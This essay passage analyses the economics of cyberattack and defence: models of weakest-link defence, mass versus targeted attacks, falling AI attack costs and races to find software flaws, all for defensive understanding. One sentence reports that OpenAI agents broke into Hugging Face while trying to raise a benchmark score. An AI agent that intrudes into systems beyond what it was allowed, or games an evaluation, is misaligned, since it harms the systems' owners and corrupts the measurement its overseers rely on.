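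| Uncertainty about attack costs | Initial defenses, with no later chance to add more | Initial defenses, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack, if it can add more later | Return on security spending, if it can add more later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Low (1) | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

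A defender with only one chance to invest buys an extra defense when it is slightly unsure, and gives up on defense completely when it is very unsure. A defender that can add defenses later starts with fewer and learns from attacks which others it needs. At low uncertainty, its return is 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for one that must buy everything in advance. Leaving some defenses out at first can look negligent, but it may be a sensible way to avoid paying for protection against attacks that never come.

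Böhme and Moore's real-world example is UK payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they expected. Criminals then cloned cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, or made purchases that didn't require presenting a card. Losses from these purchases rose much more than the banks had forecast, and many banks began giving customers devices to check PINs for online payments too.

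*The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) lists the conditions that must hold for waiting to make sense. The defender must be able to react after an attack and must be unsure which attacks are easiest. A successful attack must not be catastrophic, and upgrading the defenses later must not involve large upfront costs.

Cheap self-scanning weakens the case for waiting because it reduces uncertainty. In the table, going from high to low uncertainty raises the number of initial defenses from 7 to 9 and cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%. But the defender in this model already has a list of threats and doesn't know their order. A scanner that returns 500 unranked flaws makes the list longer and may not help. An agent that tries to build a working exploit for each flaw is more useful, because the time it takes helps the defender estimate the cost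 of an attack.

AI also affects the other conditions, in different directions. Waiting to fix things becomes more attractive if AI makes repairs cheaper, but riskier if it makes attackers faster. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker uses one opening per round and the defender then gets a turn. A real attacker with many agents might use ten openings before the defender has closed the first. A single successful attack may be too much for a hospital or a power company, in which case self-scanning is worth paying for even if it reduces uncertainty only a little.

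Heitzenrater and colleagues extend the model to the period before release, when developers can spend money on reviewing the design and testing the code. Reviews and tests reduce uncertainty and make attacks more expensive, and in the model they raise the return on security spending and lower costs after release. The paper cites estimates that fixing a defect in operation costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it while developers are still writing the requirements. Those estimates predate AI coding tools, which may have narrowed the difference. The model also assumes that developers correctly fix every flaw they find, so a team with a long backlog would gain less.

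As Böhme and Moore point out, a defender that waits for an attack counts only its own losses. Better information doesn't solve this problem. A vendor may lose little while learning from the first attack on its product, even if its customers lose much more.

### Teams on both sides

Chowdhury and Topolyan, in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, consider a group of defenders and a group of attackers. The strength of the defense follows the weakest-link rule, and the strength of the attack follows the best-shot rule. The probability that the defense holds is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

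Like the weakest-link game without an attacker, this game has a range of equilibria. In all of them, the defenders exert equal effort and only one attacker is active. In the equilibrium that is best for the defenders, if each unit of effort costs 1, the defense holds with probability v/(v + w), where v is what the least motivated defender has at stake and w is what the active attacker stands to gain.

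The large and small vendors from the previous section gain 10 and 4 if the system works. Suppose an attacker gains 4 if it fails. Under the weakest-link rule, the defense holds half the time, because only the small vendor's stake counts. If the vendors' efforts added up instead, the large vendor would do all the work and the defense would hold 71% of the time. Cutting the attacker's costs tenfold changes these odds as much as raising its gain to 40, so under the weakest-link rule the defense would hold only 9% of the time. If the vendors' costs also fell tenfold, the defense would again hold 50% of the time.

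Attackers can free ride too. Suppose two attackers would gain 6 and 4 from a successful attack. In one equilibrium, the more motivated attacker acts and the defense holds 40% of the time. In another, the more motivated attacker leaves the job to the less motivated one, and the defense holds 50% of the time. This is the best-shot problem from the previous section, but here it helps the defenders.

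Attackers' tendency to leave the work to each other probably helps defenders only against certain groups. The model assumes that everyone in the attacking group benefits when one member succeeds. That may be true of activists who want a service to go down, or of allied intelligence agencies that share what they collect. Rival criminal gangs keep what they steal, so they have little reason to leave a target to someone else.

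In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags identify another way attackers interfere with one another. In some equilibria of their model, an attacker holds back because a stronger attack would make it worthwhile for the defenders to protect themselves. Cheaper protection leads to weaker attacks, since the attacker has to stay below a lower threshold. Several attackers acting separately find it hard to maintain this restraint, and their combined attacks become strong enough that the defenders protect themselves. Fultz and Grossklags suggest that this may explain why some malicious programs remove their rivals from an infected machine or install security patches on it. If AI lets many more people launch attacks, this restraint should become rarer, and defenders would have more reason to pay for protection.

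### Making the attacker win several times

A defender can also shift the weakest-link problem to the attacker by placing several barriers in a row. The attacker must then get through all of them, so the defender needs only one to hold. In Hausken's model, the results for such a system are those for a weakest-link chain with attacker and defender swapped.

The same swap works for the Blotto formula. With equal budgets, the attacker wins half the time if there is one barrier, but only 10% of the time if it has to win at five. The defender does best by putting its whole budget into one barrier chosen at random, because the attacker doesn't know which one and needs to spend enough to win at all five. This works less well if the attacker can study each barrier before deciding how much to spend on it, as intruders often can.

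A barrier behind many entry points is especially valuable. In the product with 200 components and an 18% yearly risk, suppose the developers add an inner barrier that independently stops 90% of the intruders who get through any component. The yearly risk of a full compromise falls to 1.8%. Without the barrier, the developers would have to make all 200 components ten times safer to get about the same result.

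Hausken finds that a defender should prefer a backup for each part of a system to a backup of the whole system. Suppose a system needs two parts, each of which survives an attack 90% of the time. The system survives 98% of the time if each part has a backup, and 96% of the time if there is a second copy of the whole system. Backups help keep a service running, but they make data harder to keep secret, because an attacker can steal it from any copy.

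Networks combine the weakest-link and best-shot rules. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who needs one working path between two points. A path works only if every node on it holds, so the attacker has to break at least one node on every path. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find that an attacker trying to disconnect a network randomly picks one set of nodes that is just enough to do so, and attacks only those. Extra connections help the defender by making these sets larger.

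AI could weaken layered defenses in two ways. First, the calculations assume that barriers fail independently, but if several use the same library, one flaw may open them all. Second, cheaper attacks allow more attempts. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of three barriers gets through all of them 12.5% of the time. With 20 tries, independent results and no penalty for failing, the attacker has a 93% chance of getting through at least once. Defenders therefore need to make failed attempts set the attacker back, for example by using the first alarm to find and close the hole that let the intruder reach the inner barrier.

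## Attackers who choose among many victims

In the previous section, the attacker wants to break into one particular system. A criminal who wants money usually has millions of possible victims and can drop any who prove difficult. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that this makes the weakest-link rule a poor guide to who gets hurt, and that an attacker working at scale faces the sum of everyone's efforts.

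### Why most careless users escape harm

A survey that Florêncio and Herley cite found that 90% of people shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. If attackers always found the weakest link, most of these people would regularly lose their accounts, but estimates at the time were that fewer than 5% did each year. One reason is that there are too few attackers to target everyone. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates that with two billion people online, even two million attackers would each have a thousand users to attack.

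The other reason is profit. If an attacker tries one method on N people, the expected profit is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N).

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker then gains, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, and C(N) is the cost of reaching everybody. Each pᵢ falls as person i takes more care, so the attacker's income depends on how careful everyone is. If enough people resist an attack, it loses money and nobody attempts it. The few who would have fallen for it then escape, free riding on the others' caution.

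In Florêncio and Herley's example, a bank customer uses their dog's name as a password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account for every million people attacked. If the account holds $100 and 100 attackers have the same idea, each earns an average of $1 from attacking a million people. The password would still be very weak against a thief who knows the dog's name.

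The number of people who share a weakness therefore matters, as well as its severity. Florêncio and Herley conclude that everyone can be sloppy, as long as they are sloppy in different ways. In the "weakest-target" game of Grossklags and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker knows who is least protected, always hits that party and spares the rest. Florêncio and Herley's attacker has to spend resources on an attack to find out who is poorly protected.

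The match with total effort isn't exact. Once a person is careful enough to resist an attack, further care doesn't reduce the attacker's income. A mass attacker who gets past users must then get past the bank's checks, which follow the best-shot rule because the theft fails if any one of them catches the transfer.

### How many victims an attacker needs

Herley distinguishes two kinds of attack by how their costs grow. In a *scalable* attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. In a *targeted* attack, each additional person takes additional work. Roitzsch's slides on Herley's work, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), compare the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. The same sum would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. Herley infers in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in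 a World of Scale* that targeted attackers have to ignore almost everyone and look for victims worth far more than average.

An AI agent that probes one website after another is making targeted attacks in this sense, since each site takes additional computing time. But its cost per site can be as low as only scalable attacks used to allow. Suppose 2% of 10,000 websites are vulnerable and each vulnerable site yields $500. At $20 per attempt, attacking them all brings in $100,000 and costs $200,000, so the attacker loses $100,000, even though attacking only the 200 vulnerable sites would have been profitable. At $1 per attempt, the total cost falls to $10,000 and the attacker makes a $90,000 profit.

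An attack breaks even when the share of sites that are vulnerable equals the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. Here that break-even share falls from 4% to 0.2%. Such a drop in cost is realistic. In AISI's price comparison, a task cost $12.50 with the older model and $0.28 with the newer one. If an attempt on a website cost the same, the break-even share would fall from 2.5% to about 0.06%.

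A lower break-even share also means that careless owners get less protection from the fixes other owners make. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 sites are vulnerable. At $20 per attempt, the attack stops being profitable once slightly more than 100 owners fix their sites, and the remaining owners, almost 400, are safe without doing anything. At $1, more than 480 owners would have to fix their sites before the rest were safe. Herley acknowledges that if attacks cost nothing, the profit constraint disappears and a defender can't safely neglect anything. As attempts get cheaper, each site has to rely more on its own defenses, and the earlier models of one attacker and one system become more relevant.

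Attackers could also avoid wasted attempts by working out in advance which targets are vulnerable. Herley thinks this is harder than it sounds. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, they have to find signs that are 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Herley compares this with mammograms, which flag 94% of people with breast cancer and 6.5% of those without it, a ratio of about 14.5.

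Websites are easier to sort than bank customers because many sites reveal which software they run. Suppose a quick and nearly free check flags 80% of the vulnerable sites in the original example and 10% of the safe ones. The attacker then tries 1,140 sites instead of 10,000 and earns $57,200 even at $20 per attempt. At $1 per attempt, sorting would earn $78,860, less than the $90,000 from attacking every site. Cheaper attempts therefore help attackers most when they can't tell which targets are worth attacking.

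### Software that was not worth attacking

Florêncio and Herley mostly discuss passwords and bank accounts. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use similar accounting for flaws in software. In their model, the value of an attack is

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

An attacker develops an exploit once, however many victims there are. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Criminals have therefore mostly attacked popular software, even though it is better protected.

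Suppose each victim is worth $5. An exploit for a popular program costs $1 million to develop and earns $49 million after costs. An exploit for an obscure program costs $100,000, but its users are worth only $50,000 in total, so nobody builds it. If AI cuts both development costs tenfold, the profit from the popular program rises by less than 2%, while the obscure program goes from a loss of $50,000 to a profit of $40,000. For programs with the same exploit cost as the obscure one, the smallest user base worth attacking drops from 20,000 people to 2,000. A thousand obscure programs of this size would yield a profit of $40 million, compared with $49.9 million from the popular one.

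This weakens the protection that Florêncio and Herley found in diversity. Being careless in different ways protected people because the attacker needed a separate effort to exploit each kind of carelessness. Copies of a single program never had much diversity, since every copy of the same version has the same flaw.

Carlini and colleagues wrote when models could find simple flaws in little-used software but not in the best-protected systems. Models have since found flaws in the best-protected systems too, which gives attackers more targets but does not make obscure programs less profitable to attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise predicts that attackers will use AI agents against niche and custom systems that used to take too much manual work to attack.

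*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) recounts the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's account of the same change, which focuses on the experts. A small number of experts spent their time on the software whose unknown flaws sold for the most. Most other code had no real defense except that it wasn't worth an expert's scarce time. Automated discovery takes that protection away from everyone who runs such code.

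Chlipala replies that defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws in their code before releasing it, and can write mathematical proofs that rule out whole classes of flaws. Sistany agrees but thinks Chlipala underestimates the problem of old systems. Scanning code before release requires control over how the software is built, and a proof requires a precise specification of what the code should do. Organizations have neither for much of the software now in use. Replacing it could take a decade, while attackers can begin using a new model on the day they get it.

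### Organizations that relied on being ignored

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the organizations with the most to lose from this change as *trailing-edge*. They run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Such organizations are common. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

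Firms that neglected security may have been making a reasonable choice. Suppose a successful attack would cost a firm $50,000, and the firm could prevent it by spending $2,500 a year on faster updates. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the firm expects to lose $500 a year and is better off doing nothing. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 10%, it expects to lose $5,000 a year and should pay for the updates. But the firm can't observe this chance directly, and after years without an attack it will have come to believe that the risk is low.

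Companies tend to increase their security spending sharply after an attack, according to Murphy and Stone, who expect many to wait for one this time too. Waiting fails Heitzenrater and colleagues' test if the company must then pay a large sum to replace a 20-year-old ordering system.

AI tools may help such firms less than they help a large technology company, which has staff to act on the results. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them. It suggests that an AI system could instead inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. A firm could buy this kind of inner barrier without changing the old code.

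### When protection sends attackers elsewhere

In Florêncio and Herley's account, one person's care protects others by making the crowd less profitable to attack. But one defender's protection can also put others at greater risk. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers an attacker who picks the victim with the highest expected value, meaning the chance of success multiplied by what a success is worth. That victim need not be the least secure, since a well-protected bank may be worth more than a careless shop. When a defender improves its security, the attacker moves to another victim.

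Suppose an attacker has time for one target. The attacker could steal $100,000 from a bank with a 30% chance of success, for an expected gain of $30,000, or $60,000 from a retailer with a 40% chance, for an expected gain of $24,000. The attacker picks the bank. If the bank spends $5,000 to cut its risk to 20%, the expected gain from attacking it falls to $20,000 and the attacker turns to the retailer. The bank has avoided an expected loss of $30,000, but the expected loss to the two firms together has fallen by only $6,000.

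The retailer now has a reason to spend $5,000 too, which cuts its risk to 30% and its value to the attacker to $18,000, so the attacker goes back to the bank. The two firms have spent $10,000 to reduce their combined loss from $30,000 to $20,000. They are no better off, and the bank has a reason to start spending again. Bono argues that such competition leads to too much spending on private defense and too little on sharing information about attacks, which would help everyone. But Bono's formal model has only one defender, so the paper's equations do not establish this economic argument.

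Researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to use it, because European shops also accepted US cards, which lacked PIN protection. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra found slightly fewer attack attempts overall when flaws were publicly disclosed immediately. They think attackers may similarly have turned to organizations without a security service to protect them, but they did not measure this shift.

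Whether one site's protection helps or harms others depends on what the attacker knows and how many sites it can attack. If it can't tell which sites are vulnerable and each attempt takes a lot of resources, each careful site makes all the sites less attractive to attack. If it can tell, but has time for only a few victims, each careful site pushes it toward another. If it can attack every site, neither effect matters much. In the example, an attacker with time for both firms would attack the retailer whatever the bank did. Attacks that take fewer resources could therefore reduce both this redirection and the protection that careless sites get from careful ones.

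### What crime costs after the flaw is found

After finding a flaw and getting in, an attacker still has to profit from the access. Herley argues that the hardest part of stealing from bank accounts is getting the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't recover. Each mule can be used for only one or two transactions, and thieves run out of mules long before they run out of stolen passwords. Other kinds of access were worth even less when Herley wrote. Criminals paid $100 to $180 for control of a thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that price, an attacker who spends $1 per attempt loses money even if every attempt succeeds.

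In the same example of 10,000 websites, the attacker spent $1 per attempt and collected $500 from each of 200 sites, for a profit of $90,000. If banks and other services stopped 90% of those payments, the attacker would collect $10,000 and break even. That would protect every site, including those whose owners have done nothing, so Florêncio and Herley suggest that a bank may get more from better fraud detection than from helping its customers be more careful.

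Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, avoids part of this obstacle because victims send the money themselves. AI could also make each victim more profitable. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, as well as material for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee. The model's search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but model prices have fallen a lot since.

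Labor also limits the number of victims. Suppose a gang has only enough people to negotiate with 20 victims, which it can find by trying about 1,000 sites. At $20 per attempt, it spends $20,000 to collect $10,000. At $1 per attempt, it makes a $9,000 profit, but it doesn't have enough people to extort the other 180 vulnerable sites. More gangs could form, though Murphy and Stone think that well-paid software jobs and the threat of arrest keep many skilled people out of crime. If AI takes over the negotiating too, the limit of 20 disappears.

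Florêncio and Herley also count competition among attackers as a reason attacks fail, since several attackers may have to share the same victims. But competition limits attackers' profits more than it limits the harm to victims. At $1 per attempt, ten attackers could split the $100,000 from the 200 vulnerable sites and each break even on costs of $10,000, while all 200 sites would still lose money.

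Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide and alerts both defenders and rival criminals. According to Murphy and Stone, investigators have often identified attackers by habits such as reusing the same malware. If AI agents write new attacks for each victim, those attacks might leave fewer such clues.

There is some evidence so far that these other costs are holding crime back. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* reports on a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, who found that "vibe coding", or writing software by giving instructions to an AI model, had changed the cybercrime business little. But the study covers the early effects of AI coding help, and an agent that carries out a whole attack would save criminals much more labor than a better programming tool.

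Attackers who don't want money face fewer of these limits. Florêncio and Herley leave out spies, vandals and people with a grudge, because such attackers may want one particular victim and needn't make a profit. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't after money either, since Sistany recounts that they were trying to get a better score on a benchmark.

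## The race to find the same flaw

Attackers, whether they want money, secrets or a higher benchmark score, often get in through a flaw that defenders haven't fixed yet. AI helps both sides search for such flaws, often in the same code. The defenders' search is a best-shot problem because one defender's report can protect every user, but it is also a weakest-link problem, since a single missed flaw can be enough to let an attacker in.

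### Why the last few flaws matter most

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders find and fix 90, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each of the ten that remain. The probability that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the defenders fix 99 flaws, the probability is 5%. But if the program has 1,000 flaws and the defenders fix 99% of them, ten remain and the probability is about 40% again. So defenders who know only the share of flaws they have fixed can't tell how safe the program is.

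The first fixes achieve very little. With all 100 flaws in place, the attacker succeeds 99.4% of the time, and fixing 50 lowers this only to 92%. Fixing another 40 lowers it to 40%. Each fix helps more than the one before, unlike in Varian's model, where effort has diminishing returns. A vendor that can afford to fix only half its flaws gets little for its money, and may reasonably decide not to start.

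A second defender adds more when the two search differently. If each finds a random half of the 100 flaws, about 25 remain unfound. If both run the same tool and get the same results, 50 remain, and the second search adds nothing. Discovery is strictly a best-shot problem only when searchers duplicate one another's work.

### Are flaws sparse or plentiful?

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether defenders can ever fix all but the last few flaws in a program. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, recount the security analyst Dan Geer's point that each fix makes a program noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense.

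An attacker with time to find about five flaws has a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw in a program with 100, and a 0.05% chance in a program with 10,000. If the defender fixes 90 flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw falls from 99.4% to 40% in the first program but stays at 99.3% in the second.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) looked for signs that programs run out of flaws. If they do, and people keep searching at the same pace, reports should become rarer over time. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. Reports showed no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, and the decline for Red Hat 6.2 had other possible explanations.

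Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced 140 flaws from 1998 to 2005 back to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Developers fixed 51 of the 87 in the first three years and 21 in the last three, so the old code seemed to be running out of flaws. But the process was slow, with the median flaw lasting at least 2.6 years. If half the remaining flaws disappear every 2.6 years, removing 99% of them takes about 17 years.

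*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Serious flaws can remain even as the report rate falls. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes a faulty comparison of two numbers in network code that Provos added to OpenBSD in November 1998. The bug was present for all but about the first six months of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and Mythos Preview found it 27 years after Provos wrote it.

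Report counts also depend on how hard people look, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined a decade of flaws and concluded that factors outside the software affected the discovery rate much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that in Mozilla's and Tomcat's records, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A decline in reports may therefore mean only that fewer people were working on the problem. Likewise, we cannot infer from the surge of 2026 how many flaws are left.

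*Vulnerability Abundance* claims to settle the dispute with a proof, but the proof doesn't settle the practical question of how many findable flaws remain in a particular version of, say, a web server. That number is finite, though it may be very large. For the proof, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line program that contains 11 flaws and generates a new module with five more each time it runs. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, each in a component that somebody could fix separately, so the total has no limit. They anticipate the objection that a program built to produce flaws is not evidence about programmers' mistakes, and reply that they only need to show that such a program exists.

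The program does show that a huge number of flaws can have a single cause, since deleting the part that generates the modules would prevent all future flaws. Gaynor, who now works at Anthropic, gives a real example in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). Gaynor once helped a team with an old web application in which an attacker could tamper with every database query. The team wrote one safe function for running queries, moved every query to it and banned all other methods. This removed thousands of flaws within a week or two.

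*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a formula for how much such repairs help. If there are 1,000 flaws and each test hits one at random, fixing them all one by one takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the flaws belong to ten equal families and each repair removes a whole family, it takes about 29 tests. Whether flaws are plentiful or sparse can therefore depend on whether defenders fix them individually or remove their causes.

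### When two people find the same flaw

The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, including 20 that the first team also found. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is roughly 100. If the teams had only two flaws in common, the estimate would be 1,000.

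Before AI, different people rarely found the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined a private collection of flaws unknown to vendors and estimated that others found about 5.7% of them within a year. CyberScoop reported that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual. Still, the custom of keeping a report private for 90 days relies on a low chance that someone else will find the flaw in that time.

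Rescorla worked out what the odds mean for someone who finds a flaw and can either report it or say nothing. Reporting leads to a fix, but it also alerts attackers, who then break into machines that have not installed it. If the finder says nothing, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case the attacker uses it secretly for a while, and the public attacks follow later anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

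p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm.

At p = 5.7%, reporting is justified only if the secret attacks would do more than 16 times as much harm as the public ones. That threshold falls to 1.5 times as much harm at 40% and a ninth as much at 90%. AI therefore strengthens the case for reporting if it makes rediscovery more likely.

AI does seem to be making it more likely that different people will find the same flaw. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the HAProxy load balancer, as saying that reports to the Linux kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most were now correct, and duplicate reports from different people arrived every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In October, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming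 language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

Secrecy makes less sense in these conditions. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) quotes a maintainer who was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that an AI model had found, and to stop handling such reports in private. The Linux kernel's documentation now tells people to treat bugs they found with AI as public. Private reporting also adds to the duplication because people can't see what others have already reported, as the creator of Linux complained in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Valsorda (2026) argues more broadly that none of the premises behind confidential reporting still hold, including the premise that the finder offers maintainers rare insight and time to ship a fix before attackers have an exploit.

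These collisions are weaker evidence that flaws are sparse, because the overlap estimate assumes that people search independently. Two people who give the same file to the same model, or to similar ones, may get the same flaw even if thousands of other flaws remain.

Defenders gain one advantage when attackers use similar tools. If a defender and an attacker each find a random half of the 100 flaws, the attacker has about 25 that the defender missed. If they run the same tool and find the same half, the attacker has none, provided the defender searches first and fixes what it finds. So at least one defender should use whatever tool attackers are using, even though a second defender should use a different tool from the first.

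### The age of newly found flaws

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, proposes a different test of whether flaws are running out. If tools can find almost every flaw, they should soon be finding only those that developers added recently, so the age of newly found flaws should fall toward zero. In April 2026, neither the average nor the median age of curl's vulnerabilities had started to fall. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the curl release planned for October would fix 22 more.

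Lbath and colleagues studied the age of flaws across a wider range of software. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Most of this increase came from the general rise in reports, since the share of old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of those elsewhere, so the result may not hold for most software. In the code where they could date flaws, they found no sign that flaws were running out.

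The 2026 figures show that defenders aren't close to finishing with this code, but the remaining supply of flaws could be large and finite or practically unlimited. A team clearing a finite backlog would also find many old flaws at first, and the age of the flaws it found would fall only near the end.

Better methods also keep increasing the number of flaws that people can find. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a team at Arizona State University that used older GPT models to search the Linux kernel and found about 300 flaws. The team found about 600 with a better workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. It could no longer write reports as fast as it found flaws. Even if the team had fixed every flaw from its first search, its later methods would still have found hundreds more.

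### Does more searching eventually favor defenders?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can favor offense first and defense later. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. Once both search a great deal, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and the attacker can no longer exploit most of the ones it finds.

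The table illustrates this with a program that has 100 flaws. Each side searches independently and finds 63% of the flaws with one unit of effort, and the defender immediately fixes everything it finds.

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
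| 0.1 | 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 23 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, which leaves it with 25 that the defender missed. As both sides find more, the defender gains quickly. The defender would eventually gain even if the attacker always searched ten times as hard, because the attacker has nothing left to find once the defender has fixed every flaw.

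However, this result depends on a fixed stock of flaws, and most software keeps changing. Suppose developers add ten new flaws a month, and each side would take ten months on average to find any particular one. Attackers find five of each month's flaws first, and each stays usable for another ten months on average until the defender finds it, so about 50 are usable at any time. If both sides search ten times as fast, attackers still find five a month first, but each stays usable for only one month on average. About five are then usable at any time, which leaves the defender better off but still far from safe.

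Majumdar and Chavan prove a related result. If the set of possible attacks is finite, and the defender always has some minimum chance of finding each one and never undoes a repair, the defender eventually blocks them all. If the set keeps growing, the defender can eventually block each particular attack and still have others open at every moment. To bring the number of usable flaws close to zero, a vendor has to search new code before releasing it. In the example, a check that catches 90% of new flaws before release would cut the average number of flaws attackers can use from five to 0.5.

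The table also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only 90% of them, the attacker ends up with ten usable flaws in the last row and can still get in however much the two sides spend. In practice, maintainers fail to fix many of the flaws that AI users report to them.

Finally, the table assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. If only a newer model can find five of the 100, and only the attacker has that model, the defender can't remove those five however long it searches with the old one. Giving defenders early access to new models reverses this advantage for a few months.

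Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore works best for a product that changes slowly and whose vendor fixes flaws quickly. For the Linux kernel, the Arizona results and the old flaws suggest that searchers have not reached the stage where additional effort finds fewer new flaws. If so, extra searching may still be giving attackers new opportunities.

### Making the search unprofitable

A defender doesn't need to find every flaw if it can make searching a waste of money. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender and an attacker race to find a flaw. The defender finds it at rate m, and if the attacker gets there first, the defender repairs the damage at rate μ. The attacker gains v per month while the flaw stays usable. Each unit of search effort costs the attacker c and adds r to its rate of discovery. The attacker has no reason to search if

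m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

The left side is the defender's discovery rate times its repair rate. The right side is a threshold that rises as the attacker's search gets cheaper or more productive.

Suppose a usable flaw earns the attacker $10,000 a month, and each unit of effort costs $1,000 and raises the attacker's monthly discovery rate by 0.1. The threshold is then 1. A defender just meets it by taking a month on average to find a flaw, and another month to repair the damage if the attacker finds it first. Against this defender, the attacker's first unit of effort gives roughly a 10% chance of earning $10,000, so its expected return equals its $1,000 cost.

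If AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort to $100, the threshold rises to 10. If the defender doesn't improve, the attacker starts searching and wins the race 68% of the time. The defender can restore deterrence by finding flaws ten times as fast, or by both finding and repairing them slightly more than three times as fast. If the defender finds flaws only five times as fast and repairs them no faster, the attacker still wins 29% of the time.

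Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan find that, for a fixed speed of repair, the most a defender should pay per unit of discovery to deter the attacker completely is proportional to c/(v × r). If attacks become ten times cheaper, the defender's search must become ten times cheaper too, or the defender may do better to accept some break-ins. If AI lowers both costs by the same factor, deterrence remains as worthwhile as before.

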